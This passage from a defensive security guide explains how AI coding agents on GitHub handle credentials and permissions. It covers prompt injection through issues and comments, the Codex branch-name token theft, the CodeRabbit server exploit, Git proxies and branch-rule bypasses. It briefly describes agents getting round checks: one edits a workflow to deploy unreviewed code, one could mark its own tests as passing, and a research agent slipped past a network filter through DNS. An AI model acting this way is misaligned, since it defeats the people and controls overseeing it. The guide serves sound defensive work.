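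Ben can also lend Claude one of his personal connectors, his own links to other services, for a task in the channel. According to Anthropic's July documentation, Claude could use these connectors only in private messages, but by December it could use them in a channel after asking their owner. Other people's requests in the thread run with the channel's access, so the designer can't use Ben's connector directly. She can still write in the thread while Claude works on Ben's task, and Anthropic has designed Claude to treat what she writes as information, not instructions.

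### Schedules and events

When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody has to request the work at the moment it starts. GitHub introduced automations for Copilot cloud agent on 2 June 2026, and each one covers a single repository. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) lists uses such as trying to fix failing tests each night and labelling new issues as they come in.

Anyone with write access can create an automation, according to GitHub, and organisations allow automations by default once the agent is enabled. An automation can run hourly, daily or weekly, or in response to an event such as a new issue. GitHub attributes the resulting code and pull requests to the person who created the automation, even if a colleague's issue triggered it while that person was on holiday.

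When an event triggers an automation, GitHub checks whose action caused it and by default ignores events from people without write access. To accept those events, an administrator has to turn off the repository setting "Only allow automations to be triggered by users with write access". GitHub warns that event-driven prompts may include text from people the firm doesn't trust, and it lets the automation's creator choose which tools it may use.

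The default protects Shop from Chloe, but it also makes the issue-labelling automation nearly useless there, because customers write most of the new issues. This didn't matter at launch, when automations worked only in private and internal repositories, with support for public ones to follow. Once public repositories are supported, Ana will have a good reason to turn the setting off. If she does, she should limit the labelling automation to adding labels. Because the setting covers the whole repository, she should also check what every other event-driven automation there can do.

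A scheduled run passes the check because no outsider triggers it, but it may still read what outsiders have written. GitHub also acknowledges that an issue opened by one automation could trigger another. Suppose Ben's nightly automation summarises open issues into a new issue. If GitHub treats that issue as Ben's, a second automation would accept it as coming from someone with write access, even though some of its content came from Chloe. GitHub addresses this by holding the repository's workflows on the resulting pull request until a person with write access approves them.

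Claude Tag has a similar feature called routines, which start on a schedule, on activity in a channel or on an event in a repository. They have the same access as a request typed in that channel. If Ana removes Claude from the channel, its routines stay saved, and adding Claude back restores them. Before doing so, she should check the list for routines set up by people who have since left.

Auto-fix lets Claude manage a pull request for Ben and act on reviewers' comments. According to Anthropic, Claude asks Ben about comments that are ambiguous or affect the design, and otherwise pushes any clear fix that doesn't conflict with its earlier instructions. A comment's clarity is little evidence of the reviewer's authority to request changes. Outsiders can usually comment on pull requests in a public repository such as Shop, so Ben may prefer to leave auto-fix off there.

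### Steering a laptop from a phone

With Remote Control, Ben can use his phone to direct the agent on his laptop through Anthropic's servers. His Claude login authorizes these commands. GitHub is not involved until the agent pushes, and the agent then uses the same credential Ben uses when he pushes by hand.

Anthropic protects the connection with several short-lived credentials, each good for a single purpose. They limit what someone could do with one stolen from the connection, but they don't restrict what the agent does once it has an instruction. From the phone, Ben can choose Manual, Accept edits, Plan or Auto mode, and he can attach files, which Claude Code downloads to the laptop. A line that starts with an exclamation mark runs as a command when typed in the terminal, but reaches Claude as an ordinary message when sent from the phone. Ben therefore can't run commands directly this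 way from the phone, but he can still ask Claude to run them.

Remote Control covers only sessions that Ben connects, unless he or his firm has set Claude Code to connect every session automatically. With that setting, each session he leaves open at the office can be reached from his account. The setting gives nobody else access, because the sessions appear only in his own Claude apps.

On Team and Enterprise plans, Remote Control is off until an Owner enables it. If the firm uses custom roles, a member needs permission for both cloud sessions and Remote Control. An IT department can also disable Remote Control on a particular computer. That setting applies however the user has signed in, so Ben can't get round it on a company laptop by switching to a personal plan, as he could with the firm's Claude settings.

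### What a stolen phone or account yields

Most people stay signed in to the apps on their phones, so a thief who takes Ben's phone while it is unlocked may get into his Claude, GitHub and Slack accounts at once. Someone who hijacks a single account gets less access, but can use it from anywhere.

| Arrangement | With Ben's unlocked phone | With a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the terminal, Remote Control off | No way to direct the agent on the laptop | The same, if the thief has only his Claude account |
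| Claude cloud sessions | His past sessions, and new ones on every repository that his connection reaches | The same from any computer, with his Claude account |
| Remote Control | Any connected session, running with the laptop's files and logins | The same with his Claude account, unless Trusted Devices blocks the thief's device |
| Copilot cloud agent | Through the GitHub app, tasks in repositories that he can write to | With his GitHub account, the same, plus everything else that he can do on GitHub |
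| Claude Tag | Through Slack, whatever Claude can do in his channels, including in repositories that he can't open himself | The same, with his Slack account |

The laptop is the worst loss, because the agent there may be able to reach Ben's other projects and saved keys. It is also the easiest to prevent, since the laptop has to be on with Claude Code running and Ben can close the session before he leaves. Of the others, only Claude Tag can let a thief gain more repository access than the victim had.

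A screen lock is the main defence against a stolen phone. Trusted Devices helps less in this case because Ben's phone is already enrolled. A thief with the unlocked phone gets no further prompt until 18 hours after Ben's last sign-in or confirmation.

The feature does better against a thief who has only Ben's account. Anthropic offers to enrol a device only shortly after a full sign-in, so someone who has copied the login from Ben's browser, without his password, should fail. A thief who can complete the whole sign-in can presumably enrol their own device. Single sign-on helps here because the firm's identity system handles the sign-in and can require a second factor or block an account that Ana has closed. These checks happen only at sign-in, though, and a phone that is already signed in may not have to sign in again for some time.

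To cut off the thief, Ben can remove the phone from his list of trusted devices, which cancels its credential at once. If he can't sign in, an administrator can use "Sign out everywhere", which ends all his Claude sessions and removes all his enrolled devices. On a personal plan, which has no administrator, he would have to deal with it himself. Signing out of Claude doesn't sign the phone out of GitHub or Slack, so the firm has to end those logins too.

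None of this necessarily stops a task the thief has already submitted, because a cloud session doesn't need a signed-in device to keep running. Ben should check his session list for tasks he didn't start, and Ana may want to suspend the Claude app on GitHub while he does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes this problem among the failures of agent systems: checking permission at the start of a task isn't enough, because withdrawing it has to interrupt agents mid-task.

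Anthropic's products only partly meet that standard. If an Owner turns off Remote Control for the firm, connected sessions disconnect, but Claude Code fetches the policy only about once an hour, so a thief could keep control for up to about an hour. In Claude Tag, according to the July documentation, a thread keeps the connections it started with, even if an administrator later changes the channel's settings. According to the December documentation, deleting the bundle revokes its credentials everywhere, although running sessions may keep a credential briefly. In an emergency, deleting the bundle is therefore safer than editing the channel, even though it also cuts off every other channel that uses the bundle.

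Role permissions have to be in place before the theft. They can't help with Ben's account, because he needs cloud sessions for his work, but they reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. The designer doesn't need Remote Control or cloud sessions, and if Ana also takes her out of the payments channel, a thief with the designer's phone can't use Claude Tag there to reach Billing.

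## Where the credential is kept during a task

The checks on who may direct an agent can fail, and Ben can pass on Chloe's instructions without noticing. How much an attacker gains then depends partly on whether the agent's commands can read the token that gives access to the repository. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, warns that "a credential the agent can read is a credential the agent can send anywhere". A copied token works from the attacker's own computer, where none of the session's limits apply, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

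Some providers keep the repository token on the machine where the agent runs its commands. Others give that machine only a substitute and route its requests to GitHub through a Git proxy, a server that adds the real token to each request.

### A token inside the machine

Git and `gh` normally look for a login on the machine where they run, so keeping the token there is the simpler design. The token is also kept there when Ben runs the agent in his terminal or through Remote Control, where a command may be able to copy his saved login.

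Credentials also tend to spread to several places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about a group of AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every user of the machine could read, and in files in the agents' working folders. An agent could easily commit a file from its working folder to the repository by accident.

A token can be at risk even if it is on the machine only briefly, as OpenAI's Codex showed.

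### How a branch name exposed Codex's tokens

Researchers at Phantom Labs, the research arm of security company BeyondTrust, examined how Codex prepared a cloud task. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) traces the flaw to the name of the branch the user wanted to work on.

Codex cloned the repository into a container, an isolated environment created for the task. While cloning, it passed the branch name to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, without neutralizing characters that shells treat as instructions. An attacker could therefore put a command in a branch name, and the container would run it. The container also held, in readable form, the GitHub token it needed for cloning, so the attacker's command could read the token and send it to another server or print it in the task's output.

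The command ran while Codex was still setting up the container, and the language model was not involved. So neither a model that was better at ignoring planted instructions nor a rule that Ben must approve each of the agent's commands would have made a difference.

An attacker needed a branch on which somebody would run Codex. Chloe can't create one in Shop, but anyone with write access can, and a single branch could affect every colleague who used Codex on it. An outsider could presumably also have created such a branch in their own public repository and waited for a developer to try Codex there. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that the researchers could make the branch's name look like plain "main" in Codex's interface, so Ben would probably not have noticed anything.

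The flaw exposed two kinds of token. When a user started a task directly, the container held an OAuth token that acted for that user and had broad permissions by default. An attacker could therefore have used a branch in a minor shared project to get access to Billing through Ben's token. When somebody mentioned Codex in a pull request comment, Codex created a separate container for the code review. The researchers could extract an installation access token from that container, and this kind of token doesn't depend on Ben's rights.

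Both tokens were short-lived, but a program can use a stolen token within seconds. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers built the automation needed to compromise several users of one repository.

Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* gives the most detailed dates for OpenAI's response:

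| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI (SecurityWeek says late December) |
| 23 December 2025 | OpenAI released a first fix |
| 30 January 2026 | By this date OpenAI had strengthened its protection of shell commands and limited what the tokens could access |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI gave the flaw its "Critical Priority 1" rating |
| 30 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |

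OpenAI improved its input checks and its escaping, which makes a shell treat special characters as ordinary text. According to SiliconANGLE, it also tightened controls on tokens inside containers and reduced their scope and lifetime. The input checks and escaping fix this vulnerability, and the token limits would reduce the damage from a similar one. The token limits may also explain why the press accounts describe a broad user token, while OpenAI now describes a narrower installation access token. None of the press accounts mentions a theft by anyone other than the researchers.

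The flaw also affected Codex's command-line tool and editor extensions. Hackread notes that Codex kept login data in a file on the developer's computer, where an intruder could copy it. Changes to the cloud containers don't protect that file.

### One push through a Git proxy

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's cloud sessions, describes the other design. Git credentials and signing keys, which prove who made a commit, stay outside the machine where Claude works. If Codex had worked this way, the command in the branch name would still have run, but there would have been no GitHub token for it to steal.

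Suppose a cloud session has fixed a rounding error in Billing and wants to push a branch called "fix-rounding". Over HTTPS, Git pushes in two requests. It first asks which branches the repository has, then sends the new commits with the name of the branch to update. Anthropic's proxy handles the traffic like this:

1. The Git client on the session's machine contacts the proxy and presents a scoped credential, which Anthropic made for this purpose. The client has no GitHub token to send.
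2. The proxy verifies the credential and looks at what the client is trying to do. It rejects an attempt to delete a branch, or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag (a label on a commit, often used to mark a release).
3. If the push passes, the proxy replaces the scoped credential with Ben's actual GitHub token and forwards the request.
4. GitHub receives the commits, the branch name and a valid token. It checks that the token can write to Billing and that the push meets the branch rules, then updates the branch.

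In October 2025 the proxy also checked that a push went only to the session's configured branch. By November 2026 Anthropic said the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and told customers to use GitHub's branch rules for that.

The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API, the interface that programs use to read issues or open pull requests. Unless Ben has supplied his own token, the variable where commands look for one contains only the text "proxy-injected". The proxy substitutes the real credential after the request leaves the machine, so a script that reads the variable and sends its value elsewhere reveals nothing useful.

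Each session can use the API only for the repositories attached to it. For any other repository, the proxy returns a 403 (Forbidden) error. A session on Billing can't read Shop's issues through the API unless Ben attaches Shop too, even though Shop is public. Downloading a source archive of an unattached public repository also fails with a 403. The session can still fetch individual files from public repositories through a different route if its network settings allow it.

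This limit matters most for people who connected with `/web-setup`. Ana's token can open Shop, Billing and her former employer's Archive, but a session with only Billing attached can't use the API to read Archive. GitHub would allow that request, so the protection depends on Anthropic's proxy working correctly.

### Testing whether the token stays outside

A firm can test a provider's claim about where the token is kept. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists properties that a tester can check from inside the sandbox without special access. Code running there should be unable to read the credential in its environment, in the requests it prepares or in the usual places on disk. The credential should go only to the address configured for it. The sandbox should also have no cloud identity of its own that code could use instead of the credential.

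The paper tests a product called Corvic Security Vault, which gives the agent's code a list of connector names instead of keys. The paper's probes search environment variables and 12 well-known credential locations, and query the addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials. They also send requests to echo services, which are websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the vault attaches the key to a request going to the wrong place.

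Ben can do the simplest of these checks himself by asking Claude to print the `GH_TOKEN` variable. If the value is "proxy-injected", he hasn't put a token of his own in the session.

### Rules by method and path

NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents such as Claude Code in sandboxes, also has a proxy, and the user writes its rules. A rule lists the permitted requests by HTTP method (the type of request, such as GET for reading or POST for sending data) and path (the part of a web address after the host name). On GitHub the path usually contains the repository's name, and Git uses different paths for reading and writing.

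| What Git is doing | Method and path for Billing | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which branches exist | GET, ending in `billing.git/info/refs` | Cloning, fetching and pushing |
| Downloading commits | POST, ending in `billing.git/git-upload-pack` | Cloning and fetching |
| Sending commits | POST, ending in `billing.git/git-receive-pack` | Pushing |

The names in the second column are from the server's point of view, so "upload" means reading. If Ana left out the last rule, an agent could read Billing but not push to it.

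OpenShell's default policy gives read-only access to GitHub. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, Claude Code writes a short script and tries to push it, but the proxy denies the request before it reaches GitHub. The user reads the reason in the log and adds rules for a single repository, which take effect without restarting the sandbox. A rule can also name the programs that may use it, so the rules for pushing apply only to Git.

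In OpenShell, the agent sees a placeholder instead of the token, according to the September 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Providers*. The proxy fills in the real value only if the network policy allows the program to contact the destination and the user has tied the credential to that host, port and path. If the agent sends the GitHub placeholder to another website, the proxy returns a 403, even when the network policy allows the agent to visit that site. Expired or malformed placeholders also fail.

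The GitHub tutorial's method is less secure, because the user pastes a personal access token into the conversation with Claude. This puts a real token with the broad `repo` scope inside the sandbox. The path rules still limit what the agent can do with the token from there, but they don't limit the use of a leaked copy. Anyone following the tutorial should use the placeholder method, which it mentions at the end.

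GraphQL, a second GitHub interface, is harder to control with a proxy that sorts requests by path, because every request goes to the same address and the repository's name appears only in the request body. The tutorial's policy allows all GraphQL queries and a few named changes, such as creating an issue, and blocks others, such as deleting a repository. The rules as written don't confine queries to one repository, so they seem to let the agent read any private repository that the token can open.

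Anthropic's proxy rejects all GraphQL requests. This difficulty is a likely reason, though Anthropic doesn't give one. As a result, `gh pr` and `gh issue`, two of the tool's most useful commands, don't work in a cloud session, and neither do features that exist only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's current project boards. Claude has to use the older REST interface instead.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a system, Terok, that separates the two jobs Anthropic's proxy combines. A credentials vault hides the keys from the agent, and a Git gateway acts as a "delayed proxy" to the main repository. The delay presumably lets a person look at the agent's commits before they go any further.

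### Keys for other services

A task usually needs other secrets besides the repository token. Billing's tests might need a key to call the payment provider, and its build might need one to download a private package. Developers commonly supply these keys as environment variables, which are named values that any program in the session can read.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, everyone who uses an environment can read its variables and its setup script, the commands that prepare the machine. Anthropic tells Owners not to put secrets there. If Ana's firm shares an environment with all its staff, they can all read a key stored in a variable. Users can also set their own `GH_TOKEN`, which passes into the machine unchanged. If Ben does this to fix a failing script, he puts a real GitHub token back where the agent can read it.

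Network secrets avoid this because Anthropic's proxy adds them only after a request leaves the machine. Ben lists the hosts each key is for, and nobody can view a key's value after it is saved.

The proxy adds keys only to web requests, so a database password would presumably still need a variable. It also never adds network secrets to requests to the main public package registries, including npm's and Python's, or to any request the setup script sends. Private packages on npm's own registry therefore need another method, and the easiest is to put a token in a variable or in the script, where colleagues can read it.

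If Ben changes or removes a key stored in a variable, a running session keeps the old value until its machine next restarts after a pause. Archiving an environment leaves its network secrets attached to sessions already running there, so he should delete the secrets first. If he thinks a key has leaked, the safest step is to replace it at the service that issued it.

According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, variables last for the whole Codex task, but secrets are available only to the setup script, and Codex removes them before the agent starts work. This works for a key used to download packages but not for one that the agent's tests need. A careless setup script can defeat this protection by writing the secret to a file. OpenAI keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment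 shares that copy.

| Where the key is stored | Can the agent's commands read it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code environment variable | Yes |
| Claude Code network secret | No |
| Codex cloud environment variable | Yes |
| Codex cloud secret | No, unless the setup script saved a copy |
| Copilot cloud agent's "Agents" secret | Yes, as an environment variable |
| OpenShell provider credential | No, only a placeholder |

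GitHub masks the values of secrets in Copilot's session logs, which protects them from a colleague who reads the log but not from a command the agent runs. GitHub also withholds the secrets that the firm's workflows use, such as a deployment key, from the agent unless somebody adds them separately.

Sometimes a machine has to hold a key that the agent's code can read. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes one such key, for agents that customers run in their own environments. The key connects the environment to OpenAI, and OpenAI limits the risk by not letting it authorise anything else. For other services, OpenAI recommends a broker that adds the credentials outside the environment, much as Anthropic's proxy does.

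### What a compromised session can still do

*Caging the Agents* points out that when a proxy is used, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't get the credentials behind it. The attacker can still do a lot through the proxy. If Chloe uses a sentence in a Shop issue to take control of a session with Billing attached, the agent can read Billing's code and push new branches, and the proxy will add Ben's token each time.

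Ben can limit this by attaching only the repositories a task needs. He has no reason to include Billing in a session that reads customers' issues on Shop.

The proxy doesn't stop the agent from sending out code it has already read. That depends on the network settings, which can have gaps. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that one of its research agents had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because the network filter didn't cover DNS. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API when a session's network access is off, and that data may leave that way.

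The attacker keeps these powers for as long as the session can run, which may be much longer than the original task. If a session sits idle long enough, Anthropic reclaims its machine, but Ben can reopen the session later on a new machine with the same conversation, which may still contain a planted instruction. So deleting a session he no longer trusts is better than leaving it idle.

Short-lived tokens don't help with this, because the proxy can keep supplying valid ones. They help when somebody copies a token to use elsewhere.

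| Credential | How long it works | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| `gh` token sent with `/web-setup` | Until Ben revokes it | Use nearly all of his repository access |
| User access token | 8 hours by default | Whatever both Ben and the app can do |
| Installation access token | 1 hour | Whatever the app can do in the repositories it covers |
| Scoped credential in a Claude cloud session | Anthropic gives no figure | At most, what the proxy accepts |
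| A GitHub App's private key | Until the provider replaces it | Create new installation access tokens for any customer |

Anthropic doesn't say whether its proxy would accept a scoped credential from a different machine. Even if it did, someone who stole the credential would face the proxy's limits on repositories and pushes, which wouldn't apply to a stolen GitHub token.

### One provider, many customers

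The private key in the last row is the most dangerous of these credentials. A provider uses it to sign its requests to GitHub for installation access tokens, so the key has to be available somewhere on the provider's servers. In January 2025, researchers obtained one of these keys from CodeRabbit, a service that reviews pull requests with AI.

In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) explains how his team at the security company Kudelski Security carried out the attack. CodeRabbit checked the code in each pull request with dozens of existing analysis tools. One of them, RuboCop, can load extra program files named in its configuration, and CodeRabbit used whatever configuration it found in the repository. The team opened a pull request containing a configuration file and a program for RuboCop to load, and CodeRabbit's server ran the program. They needed only a free trial account and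 a repository of their own.

The server's environment variables held the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App, along with database credentials and keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment warning of a critical security risk, but the server still ran the code.

With the key, an attacker could have cloned customers' private repositories and pushed commits to them, or replaced the files in their software releases with malware. The write-up's title refers to write access to a million repositories, but that is CodeRabbit's own figure for all the repositories it reviews, and Amiet notes that it probably includes some on GitLab and other hosts, which the GitHub key would not open. The app had over 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering at least one repository, so the number was still very large. Amiet says each token lasts ten minutes and GitHub says an hour,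 but the difference hardly matters because the holder of the key can always make another.

The app had no permission to change workflow files, so an attacker couldn't have rewritten a customer's workflows directly. They could still have changed code that a workflow runs, which might have been enough if the workflow was badly designed.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) largely agrees with this account. The company normally ran such tools in a sandbox, and RuboCop was the only one it found running outside it. CodeRabbit switched RuboCop off within an hour of the report, replaced the company's keys within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anybody else had used the flaw or that anyone had accessed customer data. Amiet says his team looked at only a couple of installations, to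 confirm the key worked.

Amiet (2026), in *How We Exploited Qodo*, reports that his team also ran code on the server behind the GitHub app of Qodo, a code review service like CodeRabbit, and could have gained write access to its customers' repositories. In the CodeRabbit write-up, he says that some other vendors he contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

A Git proxy leaves this danger in place and in one respect adds to it. The proxy needs access to the real tokens to attach them to requests, so somebody who broke into it could use them even though Anthropic stores them encrypted. It also has to interpret branch names and other text that strangers may have written, as Codex did. Nobody has reported a breach of this kind at Anthropic. A small program with one job is easier to secure than a server that runs dozens of tools on other people's code, but Ana can't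 inspect the proxy.

Her firm could instead run cloud sessions on its own machines, in what Anthropic calls a self-hosted environment. The firm would then supply the Git credentials itself, and could create new ones for each session. But it would also have to keep them away from the agent, and it would lose network secrets, which are available only on Anthropic's machines. A small firm may be better off trusting Anthropic.

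Whichever she chooses, a stolen app key could open only those of her repositories that she selected when she installed the app. If an agent works only on Shop, leaving Billing out of the installation protects Billing even if the provider fails to protect the key.

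## What write access allows an agent to change

An agent using Ben's credential on Billing can do whatever his role permits there, except what the credential or the provider excludes. Ben has GitHub's Write role, which lets him push code, merge pull requests, edit and run workflows, publish releases and packages, and edit or delete other people's comments, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. Ana's Admin role also lets her change the branch rules and delete the repository. Write is the lowest of GitHub's standard roles that can push, so a firm that wants Ben to push code has to give him the role's other permissions too.

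A credential can be narrower than the role. CodeRabbit's app couldn't change workflow files, for example, and neither can a command-line token without the `workflow` scope. Without such limits, an agent can do all of the following:

| Act | Immediate effect | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Push a new branch | Adds commits alongside main | Workflows start, perhaps with secrets |
| Push to a colleague's branch | Changes work in progress | Someone merges or runs code they haven't read |
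| Delete a branch | Removes the name that leads to its commits | GitHub closes the branch's open pull request |
| Edit a workflow file | Changes an automated job | The job uses the firm's secrets in a new way |
| Add a tag | Labels a commit | A publishing workflow sends that version to customers |
| Merge a pull request | Changes main | Billing deploys the result |
| Comment | Adds text to a thread | A tool that takes commands from comments acts on it |

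### Other people's branches, and tags

Pushing a new branch is usually the mildest of these changes. If Ben's agent pushes "fix-rounding" to Billing, main doesn't change, and customers see no difference until somebody merges the branch.

Pushing to an existing branch is riskier because a colleague may already trust what is on it. Suppose Ana opens a pull request from a branch called "new-invoices" and Ben approves it. Ben's agent has the same right to push to that branch as he does, so it could add a commit after his approval, and Ana might merge it without looking again. GitHub calls pull requests altered this way "hijacked". A repository can be set to cancel approvals when new commits arrive, or to require approval of the latest changes from someone other than the last person who pushed. GitHub considers the first setting safer. Neither setting protects a colleague who downloads the branch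 and runs its tests on a laptop with saved logins.

Git normally refuses a push that would discard commits already on a branch, but a force push overrides that refusal. GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that a force push can remove commits that colleagues have built on, or point a branch at commits that nobody approved. Colleagues can often restore the lost work from their own copies. Work that an agent did in a cloud session can be harder to recover, because the only other copy may be on a machine that the provider will soon reclaim.

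Many projects publish a new version whenever someone pushes a tag such as "v2.4". In those projects, an agent can release software by pushing a tag. Branch protection rules cover only branches, so projects that publish this way need a separate rule for tags.

### How a push becomes a deployment

When somebody pushes a branch, GitHub runs any workflow on that branch that starts on a push, using the workflow file in the pushed commit, which may differ from the one on main. A workflow can read a secret only if its file names that secret, as Microsoft's *Manage secrets in GitHub* explains, but anyone who can edit the file can add the name.

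Billing's deployment workflow normally runs only for pushes to main. Suppose Ben's agent is working on "fix-rounding" and, while trying to get a failing job to run, removes the line that restricts the workflow to main. When the agent pushes the branch, GitHub runs the edited workflow and gives it the deployment key, and the workflow deploys the unreviewed branch to the live system. A rule on main would not have stopped this, because main hasn't changed.

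In a 2025 conference talk, Amiran Alavidze, a security engineering director at the communications company Zello, showed that anyone with write access can extract all of a repository's own secrets, whatever its branch rules, according to Conference Intel's summary, *Not So Secret*. A workflow job also receives a `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If that token has write access, code running in the job can use it to change the repository, including branches the agent can't push to. GitHub warns that Copilot cloud agent poses both risks if administrators let workflows run on the agent's code without approval.

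GitHub treats outsiders more cautiously. Chloe can copy (fork) Shop into her own account and open a pull request from the copy. According to GitHub's *Secret types*, workflows triggered by such a pull request don't receive the repository's secrets. *Compromised runners*, a guide to attacks on the machines that run workflows, adds that these workflows have read-only permissions when they start on the ordinary pull request event. Ben's agent pushes to a branch inside Shop, so GitHub gives its workflows the same trust as workflows started by anyone with write access, even if Chloe's issue gave the agent the idea for the change.

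Ana has several ways to break the link between committing and deploying:

- **Block changes to workflow files.** A push ruleset rejects any push that changes chosen files or folders, on every branch, so she could apply one to `.github/workflows/`. It works on private repositories such as Billing but not on public ones such as Shop. GitHub's own pages disagree about the price: GitHub's *About rulesets* says that the Team plan includes push rulesets, while GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* mentions only Enterprise Cloud.
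- **Move the deployment key.** GitHub (2021) describes three places to store a secret: the organization, the repository, or an environment within the repository, such as "production". Ana can put the key in an environment that only main may use. The edited workflow on "fix-rounding" would still run, but GitHub would refuse it the key.
- **Stop storing a key.** Alavidze also recommended having the cloud provider issue a short-lived credential to each workflow run. The provider can check which repository and branch the run came from before issuing it.

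Blocking changes to workflow files isn't enough by itself, because workflows usually run scripts from the repository. If Billing's test job holds the deployment key and runs `test.sh`, an agent can change what happens to the key by editing that script. The second and third measures are therefore better, provided that Ana also controls which changes reach the main branch.

### Branch rules and who can bypass them

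GitHub has two systems of branch rules, branch protection and the newer rulesets. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can. If a branch protection rule and a ruleset cover the same branch, GitHub enforces both and uses the stricter version of any requirement they share.

Either system can require changes to main to go through an approved pull request and pass tests. Both also block force pushes and deletions by default, but only after someone creates a rule that covers the branch.

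On GitHub's free plans, both systems work only in public repositories. If Ana's firm has a free plan, she can protect main in Shop, which is public, but not in Billing, which is private and where a bad push would do more harm.

A rule that only requires a pull request may do little to stop an agent. GitHub points out that the number of required approvals can be zero, so an agent with write access could open a pull request and merge it itself. Requiring tests has a similar weakness. Any person or integration with write access can set the state of any status check, which is the pass or fail mark that a test reports. An agent that can send a request to set that state could mark its own commit as passing. Naming the GitHub App that must report each result can prevent this.

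A bypass exempts a person, role or app from a rule. Branch protection exempts administrators unless Ana turns on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". A ruleset exempts only the roles, teams and apps that she adds to its bypass list.

Permission to push to a protected branch is separate from permission to bypass its protections. GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) explains that someone with only the push permission must still meet the branch's other requirements, so GitHub may reject their push. If Ana gives Ben permission to push to main, his agent gets it too, but neither can skip a required review.

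When an agent acts as an app, as Claude does when somebody mentions it on GitHub, GitHub applies the rules to the app, regardless of the requester's role. An app on the bypass list can therefore ignore the ruleset no matter who asked for the work.

Copilot shows how an app can end up on that list for an ordinary reason. GitHub used to disable the agent in any repository with a rule it couldn't meet, such as a requirement to sign commits. In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could exempt Copilot from chosen rulesets while keeping the rules for people. On 3 April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now signs every commit. If Ana added an exemption only to get round the signing rule, she no longer needs it and should remove it. An exemption covers a whole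 ruleset, so if that ruleset also requires reviews, Copilot is exempt from those.

### The same task with Ana's credential and with Ben's

Suppose Ana and Ben each start a Claude Code cloud session in November 2026 and ask it to fix the rounding error in Billing. Each session mistakenly pushes its fix straight to main instead of a new branch. Anthropic's proxy allows both pushes because main is a branch, and GitHub then applies its rules to the credential it receives. According to Anthropic, a rule that the connected access can bypass doesn't block the push.

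| Rule on Billing's main | With Ben's credential | With Ana's credential |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | GitHub accepts the push and the fix goes live | GitHub accepts the push and the fix goes live |
| Branch protection requires an approved pull request, default settings | GitHub rejects the push | GitHub accepts the push and the fix goes live |
| The same rule with administrators' bypass removed | GitHub rejects the push | GitHub rejects the push |
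| A ruleset requires an approved pull request, with administrators on the bypass list | GitHub rejects the push | GitHub accepts the push and the fix goes live |
| The same ruleset with an empty bypass list | GitHub rejects the push | GitHub rejects the push |

The second row is most likely to surprise a small firm. Ana has created a rule and has probably seen it stop Ben, so she may reasonably think main is protected. She wouldn't push to main herself without a good reason, but her agent has the same exemption without her judgement about when to use it.

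After a rejection, a well-behaved agent pushes to a new branch and opens a pull request, as Ana wanted. With the bypass removed, though, she would have to find a reviewer or change the rule before she could push an emergency fix to main.

Even then, Ana's credential is more dangerous than Ben's, because she is an administrator and can edit the rules. The token she sends with `/web-setup` has the `repo` scope, so GitHub would probably accept a request made with it to weaken the rule on main. Anthropic says which repositories a session can reach through the API but doesn't say whether its proxy refuses requests to change a repository's settings.

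Ana could avoid the problem by using a second GitHub account with only the Write role for work that she gives to agents. *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* (2026), published by Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Anthropic's products, proposes a similar approach, with a dedicated account for each project that can access as few repositories as possible. The article describes this as cumbersome. It probably is for most developers, but an administrator has more to gain and would need only one extra account.

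### Push limits by product

Some providers also limit which branches an agent can push to, whatever rules the customer has set. These limits differ by provider, and Anthropic's changed during 2026.

| Agent | Date of documentation | Branches it can push to | Other limits on pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | June 2026 | One | It can't run `git push` or other Git commands itself |
| Claude Code cloud session | October 2025 | The session's configured branch | None mentioned |
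| Claude Code cloud session | June 2026 | The current working branch | None mentioned |
| Claude Code cloud session | November 2026 | Any that GitHub lets the connected account update | The proxy rejects tags and branch deletions |
| Claude Code in the terminal or through Remote Control | November 2026 | Any that GitHub lets the developer's login update | None from the provider's proxy |

GitHub limits its agent, Copilot, most tightly. Copilot normally creates a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and can push only there. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. Ben could give it access to Ana's "new-invoices" by mentioning it in her pull request, but Copilot couldn't push to both that branch and main at once. Copilot can't merge or approve a pull request, and GitHub applies the repository's branch rules to it.

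Copilot can't run Git commands itself and relies on GitHub's software to push its changes. Even a malicious script that the agent runs therefore shouldn't be able to push to the repository by calling Git.

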